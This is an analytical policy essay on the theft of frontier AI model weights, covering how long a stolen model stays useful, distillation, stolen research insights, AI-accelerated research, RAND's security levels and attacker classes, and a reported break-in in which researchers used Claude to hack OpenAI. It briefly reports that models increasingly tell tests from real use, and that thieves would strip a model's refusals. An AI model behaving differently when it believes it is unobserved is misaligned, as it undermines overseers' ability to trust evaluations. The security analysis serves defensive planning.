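A stolen model that serves its new owner faithfully poses a different danger from a misaligned one. The harm depends on what the owner wants and how many copies the owner can run, so the useful evidence is about the state's intentions, its chips and what the model can do once it no longer refuses requests. The same model would be much less worrying in the hands of a government with modest aims, but the owner's good intentions don't help much if the model is misaligned.

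Tests of ability measure how much harm a misaligned model could do, but not whether it would do it. To judge that, researchers need to study the model's internal activity and how it behaves when it has a real opportunity to do harm and doesn't think anyone is testing it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence. If experiments showed that retraining reliably makes a model obey whoever holds the weights, there would be less reason to worry that a stolen model would pursue its own goals, but more reason to worry about how useful it would be to the state that stole it.

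## How long a theft closes the gap

A thief who steals weights gets the model as it was on the day of the theft, while the developer keeps improving its models. The models the thief could already use, either its own or open-weight ones, also improve. Eventually the thief could have had an equally good model without stealing anything, and from then on the stolen one no longer helps.

How long that takes depends on three periods, all in months:

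W = B − S − D

B is the time from a model's release until the thief can get an equally good one without stealing. S is the time from the release to the theft, and is negative if the theft comes first. D is the time the thief needs to put the stolen model to use, which can include adapting it to other chips, removing its refusals and testing it for planted behaviours. W is how long the thief then has a better model than it would have had without the theft.

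On the first day of use, the stolen model is W months of progress ahead of the thief's best alternative, and this advantage shrinks to nothing over the next W months. Doubling W doubles both the initial advantage and its duration, so the total benefit is about four times as large. Real models improve in jumps, so this is only a rough guide.

### How soon a free model catches up

Any thief can download open-weight models, so their lag sets an upper limit on B. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached a major open model's score on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a scale for comparing models over time, to when the open model's weights became public. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 and Kimi K3 95. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By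 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears.

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* uses a different index and finds a similar gap of about three months in October 2025 and an average of four months between January and May 2026. It compares the recent gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Open models are further behind in hacking. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) reported that the best open model on Epoch AI's hacking index, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched what closed models had scored six to seven months earlier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts two slightly older open models four to seven months behind, down from a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025.

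The general estimate of a three-month lag may also be too low for unusual work. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models are four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not. An intelligence service's work is probably more like a private test, since nobody has trained an open model on it.

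### Stealing a released model and an internal one

Raschka dates the release of Claude Fable 5.1 to 1 September 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro later matched its score. A thief who copied Fable 5.1 on release day and spent 30 days preparing it would have had a better model than the best free one for 34 days. The Chinese government would have had fewer days, because Moonshot had K3.1 Pro running before it published the weights. Someone who stole Fable 5.1 in October would have gained almost nothing in general ability.

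A thief gains more by stealing a model before its release than after. The table assumes that a company finishes a model four months before releasing it and that the thief copies it the day it is ready. The four months are a guess, since outsiders rarely know how long a developer has had a model. The table also assumes a lag of 3 months for general work and 6.5 months for hacking, and one month of preparation.

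| Stolen model | Work | B | S | D | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released, copied on release day | General | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Released, copied on release day | Hacking | 6.5 | 0 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Internal, copied four months early | General | 3 | −4 | 1 | 6 |
| Internal, copied four months early | Hacking | 6.5 | −4 | 1 | 9.5 |

For general work, stealing the internal model gives an advantage that lasts three times as long and is about nine times as large in total. For hacking, the total advantage is about three times as large. If the developer never releases the model, the advantage could last even longer, because rivals would have no public version to test or imitate.

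The thief's chips have little effect on W, but they determine how much work the thief can do in that time. China could run about a million copies on long tasks with 30% of its compute. In two months, those copies would do about 167,000 years of continuous work. A gang with sixteen H100s could run about 28 copies, which would do less than five years of work in the same period.

Some of that work keeps its value after the model is out of date. The thief still has the source code it stole, the weapon design it tested and the training examples it generated. A software flaw is useful until someone fixes it, though the victim's customers may be using the same model to search for the same flaws. Some attacks don't require a stolen model. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks on six versions of the browser before users had received the fixes, for roughly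 $1,000 each.

The formula also assumes a single theft. An intruder who stayed in the developer's network and copied every new model would lag the developer only by the preparation time.

### Distillation needs no break-in

B may be so short partly because rivals already learn from the leading models' answers, a practice called distillation. In a September warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse six companies of making distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies allege that since late 2024 the companies have extracted billions of tokens in millions of requests, often through resellers who hide where the requests come from. They think this greatly shortens development and reduces its cost.

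The volume of text taken from Claude is large enough to matter. CNAS cites an estimate that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax together obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens from it. An equal split would give each company 8 to 21 times as many tokens as DeepSeek's R1 was trained on in the stage where it imitated good solutions.

Distillers can also keep up with new releases. According to CNAS, when Anthropic released a new model during one campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its requests to the new model within 24 hours. Someone who stole the weights might need a month just to prepare them, and would have to break in again to get the next version. Once one Chinese company has distilled a model, others can learn from the result without using the American company's model.

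A model trained on another model's outputs tends to be weaker than that model. The agencies allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Raschka dates Fable 5's release to 9 June 2026. K3 came out that summer and was 95 days behind closed models, so it only matched one older than Fable 5. Someone with Fable 5's weights would have had all of its abilities.

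It is also unclear how much of the Chinese companies' progress depends on distillation. The Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) argues that K3.1 Pro is a counterexample, because it improved on K3 after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. Moonshot credits K3's progress to its own changes to the model's architecture. Moonshot has an obvious interest in saying so, and K3.1 Pro could have used data collected earlier. But the agencies' account has problems too, since it lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although both came out later. CNAS concedes that the test results alone can't settle the question. Chinese models do best in science and programming, which may be easy to distil but are also where a company short of compute would concentrate its effort.

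If distillation explains much of the short lag, blocking it would make stolen weights more valuable, because rivals would take longer to catch up by other means. It would have less effect on the value of stealing an internal model, which outsiders already can't distil.

### Algorithmic insights

A thief could also take the methods behind a model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) use "algorithmic insights" to mean techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. They estimate that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the compute language models needed for the same result about every eight months. At that rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of about 2.8 each year.

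Suppose a state with 2 million chips is a year behind in its methods. If it steals the missing year of insights and can apply them all, its chips can train models as well as 5.7 million could before. The insights improve every model the state trains afterwards, whereas stolen weights provide only one model. If the state's own researchers then progress as fast as before, they start from a more advanced point.

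This is a strong argument that insights matter more than weights, at least to a thief with a lot of compute. A gang with sixteen chips can run a stolen model but has little use for a better way to train one on a hundred thousand chips.

Insights may also be easier to steal than weights, which are large files that their owner can keep on a few guarded servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that insights are in code, documents, messages and people's heads, and that a spy could learn an important one from a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. The experts they consulted considered spying through people highly feasible for every class of attacker, from amateurs to the most capable states.

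A thief could use stolen weights within weeks, but would need months of experiments and training to turn stolen methods into a model. A written description may also leave out the small choices that made a method work, and some methods may depend on the victim's data or hardware. The eight-month estimate covers progress across the whole field, so a single stolen document is unlikely to provide a year's worth.

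Insights also lose their exclusivity. Researchers publish, change jobs and rediscover one another's ideas, so some of what the thief stole would soon have reached it anyway. A government would still prefer the weights if it wanted to break into foreign networks this winter, but would probably prefer the insights if it wanted the best models in three years. Stealing the weights may also give it a few of the insights, because access to a model's weights can reveal some of the innovations used to create it, according to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues.

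### If the stolen model can do AI research

The snapshot account assumes that the thief's own research goes on as before. That would be wrong if the stolen model were a good AI researcher. The argument runs as follows:

1. A good enough model greatly speeds up AI research for whoever runs it.
2. A thief with many chips gets a similar speed-up from a stolen copy.
3. The faster research produces better models, which speed up research again.
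4. So the thief can keep up with the developer, or overtake it, instead of falling back to its old position.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early and influential version of this argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought leaks of algorithmic secrets were the more urgent problem at the time. His greatest fear about weights was that China would steal a model capable of automating AI research just before progress sped up sharply. China could then automate its own research, and the American lead would vanish, however large it had been.

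In *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, a fictional American company uses its model, Agent-1, to speed up its research by 50%. The scenario estimates that stealing Agent-1's weights would raise China's research speed by nearly 50%. Chinese leaders expect they may get only one chance, because the company would notice the theft and improve its security. They have to choose between stealing Agent-1 at once and waiting for a better model, and they decide to wait and steal Agent-2.

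### How much AI was speeding up research in 2026

The first premise was mostly speculation in 2024, but there is now evidence for it. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change.

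The estimate of how much Anthropic's progress has sped up depends heavily on how one analyses the test scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a main figure of 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR suggested that the scores might have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or that Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

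Outsiders also can't check most of the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The company evidently thinks a rival could learn something useful from a few details, which fits the RAND view of how easily insights spread. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher on Epoch AI's index than the earlier trend would have predicted, which provides a little outside support for the acceleration.

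Doubling the overall pace takes more than doubling the work of each researcher. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that progress comes partly from better methods and partly from more training compute. If compute grows no faster than before, methods have to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Finding better methods takes both labour and experiments. If the two are about equally important, labour has to increase by the square of that factor, or four to nine times. New ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra guesses that labour would currently have to increase about tenfold. In informal reports, Anthropic's staff put the increase at about twelvefold.

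This is good evidence that a frontier model can speed up research at the company that built it. It is weaker evidence for the second premise, because a thief doesn't get Anthropic's staff, tools or chips along with the weights.

### Experiments need chips too

The main objection to the second premise is that AI researchers, like human ones, have to test their ideas, and the tests need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, in which

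pace of software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

Doubling both research labour and research compute doubles a company's pace, while doubling labour alone makes it 1.46 times as fast. Tadepalli argues that if AI made Anthropic's researchers more productive, the company had a strong incentive to give them more compute. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's 80% to less than half.

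If Tadepalli is right, a stolen model that doubled a thief's research labour would speed up the thief's research by about 46%, unless the thief also got more chips for experiments. That is very close to the estimate in *AI 2027*. A state could get some of those chips by taking them from paying customers. If it doubled its research compute this way, its research would speed up by a further factor of 1.37, making it twice as fast as before the theft.

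A shortage of chips also slows a thief more when research is automated. With equal human staff, a thief with a third of the victim's research compute would work at 61% of the victim's pace. But if AI copies did all the research, the chips would supply the labour as well as the experiments. A thief with a third of the chips would then have a third of both, and work at a third of the victim's pace. This is probably too pessimistic for the thief, because output grows more slowly than the number of copies. Cotra points out that ten people don't get ten times as much valuable work done per hour as one. The thief's actual pace should be somewhere between the two figures.

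However, AI researchers may need less compute for each useful result. They could test ideas on smaller models, find bugs before large runs, stop unpromising runs early and choose better ideas. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration at Anthropic over the next year. So a shortage of compute for experiments doesn't seem to have stopped progress there yet, although a thief with fewer chips might run short sooner.

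The reply is a good answer to the claim that a thief's research couldn't speed up at all. But it is weak evidence that the thief would catch up, because the victim has the same model and can save compute in the same ways. The thief would gain on the victim only if it made better use of its experiments, perhaps because a shortage of compute had forced it to be careful.

### What happens to the lead

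A small calculation shows how much depends on this dispute. Let v be the victim's pace and w the thief's, with 1 as the pace before AI sped up research. At the time of the theft, the victim's internal model is seven months ahead of the best model the thief could otherwise have, as in the earlier example. After t months, the thief can use either the stolen model or its own latest one, so the victim's lead is the smaller of

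vt and 7 + (v − w)t

The first expression is how far the victim has moved beyond the snapshot, and the second is its lead over the thief's own models. The calculation leaves out preparation time and treats all progress as software progress. The table gives leads in months of progress at the old pace, and its last column assumes the thief would have stayed at that pace without the theft.

| Assumption | v | w | Lead after 3 months | After 6 | After 12 | After 12, no theft |
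|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't speed up research | 1 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Only the victim speeds up | 2 | 1 | 6 | 12 | 19 | 19 |
| The thief lacks chips for experiments | 2 | 1.5 | 6 | 10 | 13 | 19 |
| The thief uses its chips well enough to match the victim | 2 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 19 |

The theft has no effect after seven months in the first two rows but a lasting effect in the last two, although the victim's lead never disappears. For Aschenbrenner's fear to come true, the thief would have to work faster than the victim. If the thief's pace were 2.5 and the victim's were 2, the thief would catch up in 14 months.

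The table also shows that a stolen snapshot falls behind twice as fast when the victim works twice as fast. After three months, the victim is ahead of it by what would have taken six months at the old pace. Cotra argues that because new ideas get harder to find, the help from AI has to keep growing to sustain a faster pace. The thief therefore can't rely on the stolen model alone and has to build successors that are better researchers than it is.

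Stealing the victim's research insights along with the weights would close more of the gap. Suppose the insights let the thief's own models start two months behind the victim's instead of seven. If the thief and victim then worked at the same pace, the victim's lead would stay at two months. The weights and insights together would be worth far more than the weights alone, because the weights would speed up the thief's research and the insights would spare the thief from repeating work the victim had already done.

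The last column, however, probably exaggerates how far the thief would fall behind without a theft. Epoch AI put the lag of open models at about three months in October 2025, and Raschka's figure for December 2026 is about the same. If the leading developer doubled its pace in between, a three-month lag now represents twice as much progress as before, and the followers must have averaged about 1.75 times the old pace over a year to keep the lag from growing. They may have kept up by using their own AI tools, distillation or insights from published research. The acceleration may also have been smaller than METR estimated, and the two lags come from different indices, so this is only a rough check.

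If the thief could have kept up that pace anyway, the lead after twelve months without a theft would be 10 months instead of 19. A stolen model that raised the thief's pace to 2 would then reduce the lead by only three months of progress at the old pace, which the victim now makes in six weeks. A stolen model that brought the thief only to a pace of 1.5 would be no improvement on what it already had.

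But the followers kept pace with released models, which they could test, query and imitate. A theft would be worth much more if developers kept their best models for their own research. Outsiders would then have much less to learn from, and the gap between open and released models would no longer measure how far the followers were behind the best models.

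## Security levels and which thieves get through

All these calculations assume the thief already has the weights. To get them, someone has to break into a company that knows their value, and defences that stop a gang may not stop an intelligence service. Intelligence services are also more likely than gangs to have access to data centres. Better security should therefore make thefts rarer but increase the share of successful thieves who can run the model on a large scale.

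### Five classes of attacker

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND sorted attacks into five classes of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5, after interviewing about 30 experts from government, the security industry and frontier AI companies. Developers and security researchers usually describe attackers in these terms. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the definitions in their 2026 work on algorithmic insights. The people, times and budgets below are upper limits for each class.

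| Class | Examples | People and time | Budget | Starting position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Hobbyist hackers | 1 person, several days | $1,000 | Nothing |
| OC2 | Individual professional hackers | 1 person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure |
| OC3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | 10 people, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for insiders, access to the company |
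| OC4 | Many state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | 100 people, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, intercepted communications |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | $1 billion | Infrastructure and access built up over decades |

A class describes an operation rather than an organisation, so the same state can attack one company at OC4 and another at OC5. RAND estimates that the top states can each carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but that only a handful of operations are OC5. A developer faces an OC5 attack only if a state wants its model more than almost anything else it could steal, which may well be true of a frontier model.

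The budgets exclude what a state has already paid for. An intelligence service that has found a zero-day in a popular browser can use it on one more target at little extra cost, though each use risks exposing it. A gang would have to find or buy its own, for perhaps $500,000 in RAND's example, which is half the budget of an OC3 operation.

RAND lists 38 ways to get at weights, in nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access controls, bypassing the main security system, attacks specific to AI, unusual access to data or networks (such as eavesdropping), physical intrusion, supply chain attacks and human intelligence. The experts rated how feasible each attack on an ordinary technology company would be for each class of attacker. They thought eight were probably out of reach for OC1 to OC3 but feasible for OC4 or OC5. A company that has worried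 only about criminals may never have defended against those eight.

Strong protection in one category doesn't make up for a gap in another. If an engineer leaves a spare copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, a thief can steal that copy without having to get through the stronger defenses elsewhere.

The experts agreed much more about what weak attackers can do than about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do. States hide their best operations, and many of the national security experts said the vast majority of the top-level attacks they knew about had never become public. The framework is therefore least reliable for the attackers who are most likely to have large numbers of chips.

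### What each security level adds

RAND's five security levels, SL1 to SL5, match the five classes. For instance, a system at SL3 can probably stop attacks up to OC3. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

At **SL1**, a company does what most competent firms do. It updates its software, requires more than a password to log in, keeps access logs and buys commercial security products. RAND considers this reliable only against the most trivial attackers.

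**SL2** means following the industry's best practice everywhere. Staff keep the weights on servers rather than laptops, encrypt them in transit and track every copy. Outside specialists test the defences. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, though RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at this level.

At **SL3**, the company assumes that an attacker may already be inside. It gives far fewer people access to the weights, and those people work through restricted software that makes copying difficult. Sensitive actions need approval from more than one person. The company also uses two independent layers of security, so that a single failure isn't enough for an attacker to steal the weights.

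**SL4** is meant to withstand ordinary state operations. At critical points, the company no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware. Special hardware limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, and chips use confidential computing, which protects data even during processing. The security team includes people with experience fighting intelligence agencies, and it searches for zero-days itself. RAND asks for four independent layers of security.

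At **SL5**, the company keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except for copies that serve customers. Nobody works near the weights unsupervised. The company makes its own hardware and software or gets them from extremely reliable suppliers, and it protects the weights with eight independent layers of security.

Suppose an attacker has a 30% chance of getting through any one layer. If the layers are independent, the chance of getting through two is 9%, through four about 0.8%, and through eight about 1 in 15,000. A bribed administrator may be able to open several layers at once, so adding layers reduces the risk by less than this. This is one reason higher security levels involve so much vetting and supervision of staff.

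In 2024, RAND concluded that SL5 was "currently not possible". Some of the necessary equipment didn't exist, and companies would probably need help from the national security community. Some of the experts thought SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the second group is right, security can stop gangs and most states, but not the few attackers that matter most here.

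### The SL5 Standard

In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) made a first attempt to turn RAND's top security level, SL5, into instructions developers can follow. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit whose technical group of about 100 includes security engineers from frontier developers, government specialists and data-centre providers. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to.

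Version 0.1, dated March 2026, covers only measures that take years to prepare. It adds requirements in ten areas to the US government's general catalogue of security controls. In the proposed design, the developer keeps the weights in "weight enclaves". Each enclave is in a single building and holds only approved code. The enclaves sit inside a larger network with no outside connections, where researchers and AI agents can run experiments.

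A physical limit on how much data can leave an enclave is supposed to prevent theft even if every other measure fails. How well it works depends on how heavily the developer uses the model. Suppose each copy writes 35 tokens a second, a token takes two bytes, and the limit is just high enough to let the text out:

| Copies running in the enclave | Outbound limit | Time to leak one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
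| 1,000 | 70 kilobytes a second | 5.4 months |
| 10,000 | 700 kilobytes a second | 17 days |
| 1 million | 70 megabytes a second | 4 hours |

These times assume the thief can use the whole channel, which would interrupt the developer's work and probably raise an alarm. The limit works well to protect a model with a few thousand users, but it barely delays a thief once a million copies are running. Splitting the copies among many enclaves would help only if the thief couldn't take a different part of the file from each.

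The buildings would resemble those where American agencies handle secret intelligence, with shielding against spies who pick up electrical signals. At least two authorised people would always have to be present in the protected areas.

Several parts may be impossible for now. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet its staff well enough, without government help, to keep out foreign intelligence agents. They don't know whether long-distance links between sites can withstand an attack by a state, even with several encryption devices in series. Nobody can reliably detect malicious content hidden in training data. Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on the host computer's processor for some of their protection, and chipmakers don't design commercial chips to resist physical attack. They would have to add the missing features long before production.

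The design also works better for a developer's internal models than for those it sells, because customers can't reach a network with no outside connections. This drawback is limited because a thief gains more from an internal model than from a released one. A developer could keep its newest model at SL5 and sell an older one from less protected servers.

The target date is a more serious problem. Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a developer close to automating its AI research. METR's evidence suggests that AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic in 2026. Unless developers slow down, they may spend two years or more with models worth an OC5 operation before they can protect them from one. Developers also have no agreed government standard to aim for. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that defence and intelligence agencies establish consensus guidelines and test them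 in a government facility.

### Where developers stood in 2025 and 2026

Frontier developers don't publish independent ratings of their security on RAND's scale. In a May 2025 talk, Thiergart (2025, *Security*) estimated that most developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. A few very advanced ones might have started on parts of SL4, while some were at a much lower level. She also said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own laptops, which fails even SL2. Her estimate is informal and a year and a half old, but she works with the companies' security staff.

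Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard applied to models that the company considered dangerous enough to need protection from most attackers. The standard, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025), was meant to stop theft by political hackers, criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, the company's own employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques.

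That list did not include states that target Anthropic with new combinations of attacks. The company expected to need a higher security standard to prevent theft by state-level adversaries, especially if AI progress accelerated dramatically. METR later estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, which makes such an acceleration less hypothetical.

ASL-3 therefore corresponds roughly to protection against OC1 to OC3. It would stop most thieves with few chips but was not meant to stop a determined state with many. The paper also criticises Anthropic for not setting a measurable threshold. "Highly protected" could mean that an attacker fails 90% of the time or 99% of the time.

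OpenAI's public commitments are harder to place on the scale. In August 2026, it announced in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* that it was adding more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and "further controlling access to model weights". These measures would all help against both thieves and misbehaving AI agents, but OpenAI didn't say which attackers it expected them to stop.

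On 23 July, researchers from the security firm Hacktron found a flaw connected to Discourse, a program for running online forums. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that they used Claude to get into an OpenAI employee's ChatGPT account and then into the company's internal GitHub, where it keeps private software. According to Bradbury (2026), in *Researchers used Claude to hack OpenAI*, the break-in took less than 72 hours. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) describes the attackers as three researchers in India. They told OpenAI, which fixed the flaws, cancelled the affected logins and paid them $6,500.

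There is no public evidence that the people who broke into OpenAI reached any model weights. Companies don't normally store a terabyte of weights with their source code, and at SL3 the two would be behind separate barriers. The break-in is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's outer defences were weak, but not that a similar group could have taken a frontier model. Still, a real thief would have kept going instead of stopping to claim a reward, and a state could have learned a lot from the code, perhaps including how OpenAI protects the weights.

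Three people working for three days is well within the labour of an OC2 operation. Without Claude they might have needed more people or more time, and RAND's definitions don't include work done by AI. An attacker's class may now depend partly on which models it can use and how many copies it can run.

### Fewer thefts, but by stronger thieves

Suppose developers can expect 0.3 thefts by gangs and 0.6 by top states over some period, so states account for 67% of expected thefts. Better security then reduces these figures to 0.01 and 0.3. Expected thefts fall by about two-thirds, but states now account for 97% of them. These numbers are invented, but the states' share rises whenever security reduces thefts by gangs by a larger proportion than thefts by states.

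The ratio of state thefts to gang thefts is

(nₛ × pₛ) / (n_g × p_g)

where nₛ and n_g are the numbers of attempts by states and gangs, and pₛ and p_g are the chances that one attempt succeeds. For example, 30 attempts by gangs with a 1% chance each give 0.3 expected thefts, and three attempts by states with a 20% chance each give 0.6. If better security cuts the gangs' chance to 1 in 3,000 and the states' chance to 10%, the ratio rises from 2 to 30.

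Security has this effect whenever it reduces weak attackers' chance of success by a larger factor than strong attackers'. RAND's levels do this almost by definition, since SL3 measures are meant to stop OC3 attackers but not OC4 attackers. SL5 could eventually make states much less likely to succeed too. Thefts would then be very rare, but any that happened would almost certainly be by a top state or someone inside the company.

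Better security still helps, since thefts by states fall by half in the example. But counting thefts overstates the improvement. If a state with many chips does 100 times as much harm with the weights as a gang does, total expected harm falls by about half, while the number of thefts falls by two thirds. The two figures would be closer if the main danger were a pandemic, which a gang might also cause.

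Better security also weakens the argument that thieves stay marginal. With 0.3 gang thefts to 0.6 state thefts, that argument might apply to a third of all cases, but after the improvement it applies to about 3%. If a government learns of a theft from a well-protected developer but doesn't know who was responsible, it should therefore start by assuming that the thief has data centres.

How quickly this shift happens depends on the least protected developer with a frontier model. If one company reaches SL4 while a rival with a nearly equal model stays at SL2, a gang can steal the rival's weights instead. A state can do the same to avoid a more expensive operation. Thiergart's remark that some developers were far behind the others suggests that gangs may still have had an easier target in 2025.

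### Strong hackers with few chips

The 97% figure assumes that every top state has many chips, which is doubtful. RAND doesn't list the countries capable of OC5 operations, but China and the United States are surely among them, and together they have more than four fifths of the world's AI compute. FBI director Christopher Wray implied in 2023 that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Russia also has capable intelligence services, but Banerjee thinks it lacks the chips to compete with OpenAI.

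North Korea is a clearer exception but probably a less lasting one. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on hacking, but the figure comes from a 2015 interview with a defector and may be well out of date. That budget would pay for 40 to 80 OC4 operations a year at $10 million each. A single OC5 operation could cost $1 billion, which is more than the entire budget. North Korea would also struggle to match the largest intelligence services' decades of access to foreign communications.

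North Korea would still be a likely thief at SL3, but SL4 should stop most of the attacks it can mount. This exception matters most over the next few years, when several developers will probably be between those levels. After that, better security should stop North Korea, as it did the gangs, but it may not stop Russia.

### Insiders who work for someone else

RAND puts insiders in OC3 with crime syndicates because defending against either costs about the same. But whoever an insider steals for may have far more chips than any syndicate. Moving from SL2 to SL3 can therefore stop some compute-rich thieves as well as weak ones, which works against the general trend.

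Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, is the best-known example of an insider taking AI secrets. American prosecutors charged him in 2024 with copying confidential files while secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, and a jury convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026. Thiergart does not name him but writes that an engineer left with more than 500 documents about chip design. She finds the case especially worrying because many people consider Google a leader in security.

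Ding's case is a weaker warning about weights than it first appears, because he took documents. Five hundred documents of two megabytes each total one gigabyte, a thousandth the size of a one-terabyte weights file. A company has to let hundreds of engineers read design documents, but very few of them need to copy a whole model. The companies he worked with were also young, and nothing suggests they had enough chips to run a frontier model at large scale.

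The case shows that an employee with legitimate access to secrets can serve a foreign company for months. A large firm or a state could recruit someone with access to weights in the same way. RAND lists bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job among the methods of human intelligence. An insider acting alone belongs to OC3, but one with an intelligence service's money, equipment and advice may be part of an OC4 or OC5 operation. SL3 could stop the lone insider but fail to stop one with that support.

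### Weights that change hands

A gang or a state with few chips can sell the weights to someone with many. An OC3 operation costs up to $1 million, and Banerjee thinks a buyer might pay $100 million, so a gang could fail 50 times, succeed once, and still make money.

A thief can also publish the weights. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing Meta's language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in 2024. After a leak, anyone can download the weights, and those with the most chips and no good model of their own benefit most.

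The next table adds these exceptions to the example. Its figures are again invented expected thefts.

| Thief | Weaker security | Better security |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| States with many chips | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| States with few chips | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Insiders working for a firm with many chips | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Total | 1.20 | 0.42 |
| Share by thieves with many chips | 58% | 79% |
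| Share reaching someone with many chips, if half the others sell | 79% | 89% |

The typical thief still becomes less marginal as security improves, but the jump from 67% to 97% overstates the effect. The effect could disappear if Russia made up most of the threat from states.

Resale also makes protection against weak attackers more valuable. Without sales, better security reduces the expected number of thefts by thieves with many chips from 0.70 to 0.33. With sales, it reduces the expected number of thefts that get the weights to anyone with many chips from 0.95 to about 0.38. This reduction is larger because stopping a gang from stealing the weights also stops it from selling them. SL3 is therefore useful even though the most dangerous thieves can get past it.

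SL3 and SL4 also require states to commit more resources to theft. A top state can attack an SL3 developer with one of its hundred or more OC4 operations a year. Against an SL4 developer, it would usually need one of its few OC5 operations and have to give up another important target. This could reduce both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds.

### Could AI bring the weak attackers back?

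The Hacktron break-in suggests how the trend might reverse. If three people with a commercial AI model can do what used to take ten, an attacker with an OC2 budget can carry out an OC3 attack. OpenAI warned in August 2026 that its models could find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems, and that many other models, including open ones, would soon be able to do the same. Gangs can download the open models. Security that met the 2024 standard for SL3 might no longer stop them in 2027.

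This would raise the gangs' chance of success, but it would also help states. Each copy needs 0.56 H100e on long inputs, so a thousand AI hackers would need about 560 H100e. That is more than most gangs have, but less than 0.03% of what China had at the end of 2025. A thousand copies aren't equivalent to the thousand specialists of an OC5 operation, who may know of methods years ahead of public research. But if hacking depends increasingly on running models, the attackers with the most compute will also have an advantage in stealing the next model.

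Developers can use AI to find flaws in their systems before attackers do, and they have more legitimate access to those systems than any attacker. AI also helps less with the offline parts of an attack, such as bribing an engineer or getting into a guarded building. SL4 and SL5 are designed to force attackers into that kind of work, so I expect AI to restore gangs' ability to steal weights more at SL2 and SL3 than at the higher levels.

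### A Chinese developer's position

Chinese developers that hold unreleased models have the same problem, and the United States is the most capable likely thief. American spy agencies carried out 231 cyber operations in 2011, according to press reports cited by RAND. The American military budgeted at least $3.7 billion for such operations in 2020. Many Chinese companies publish their weights and have nothing to protect after the release, but until then they have as much reason as an American company to worry about an OC5 attack.

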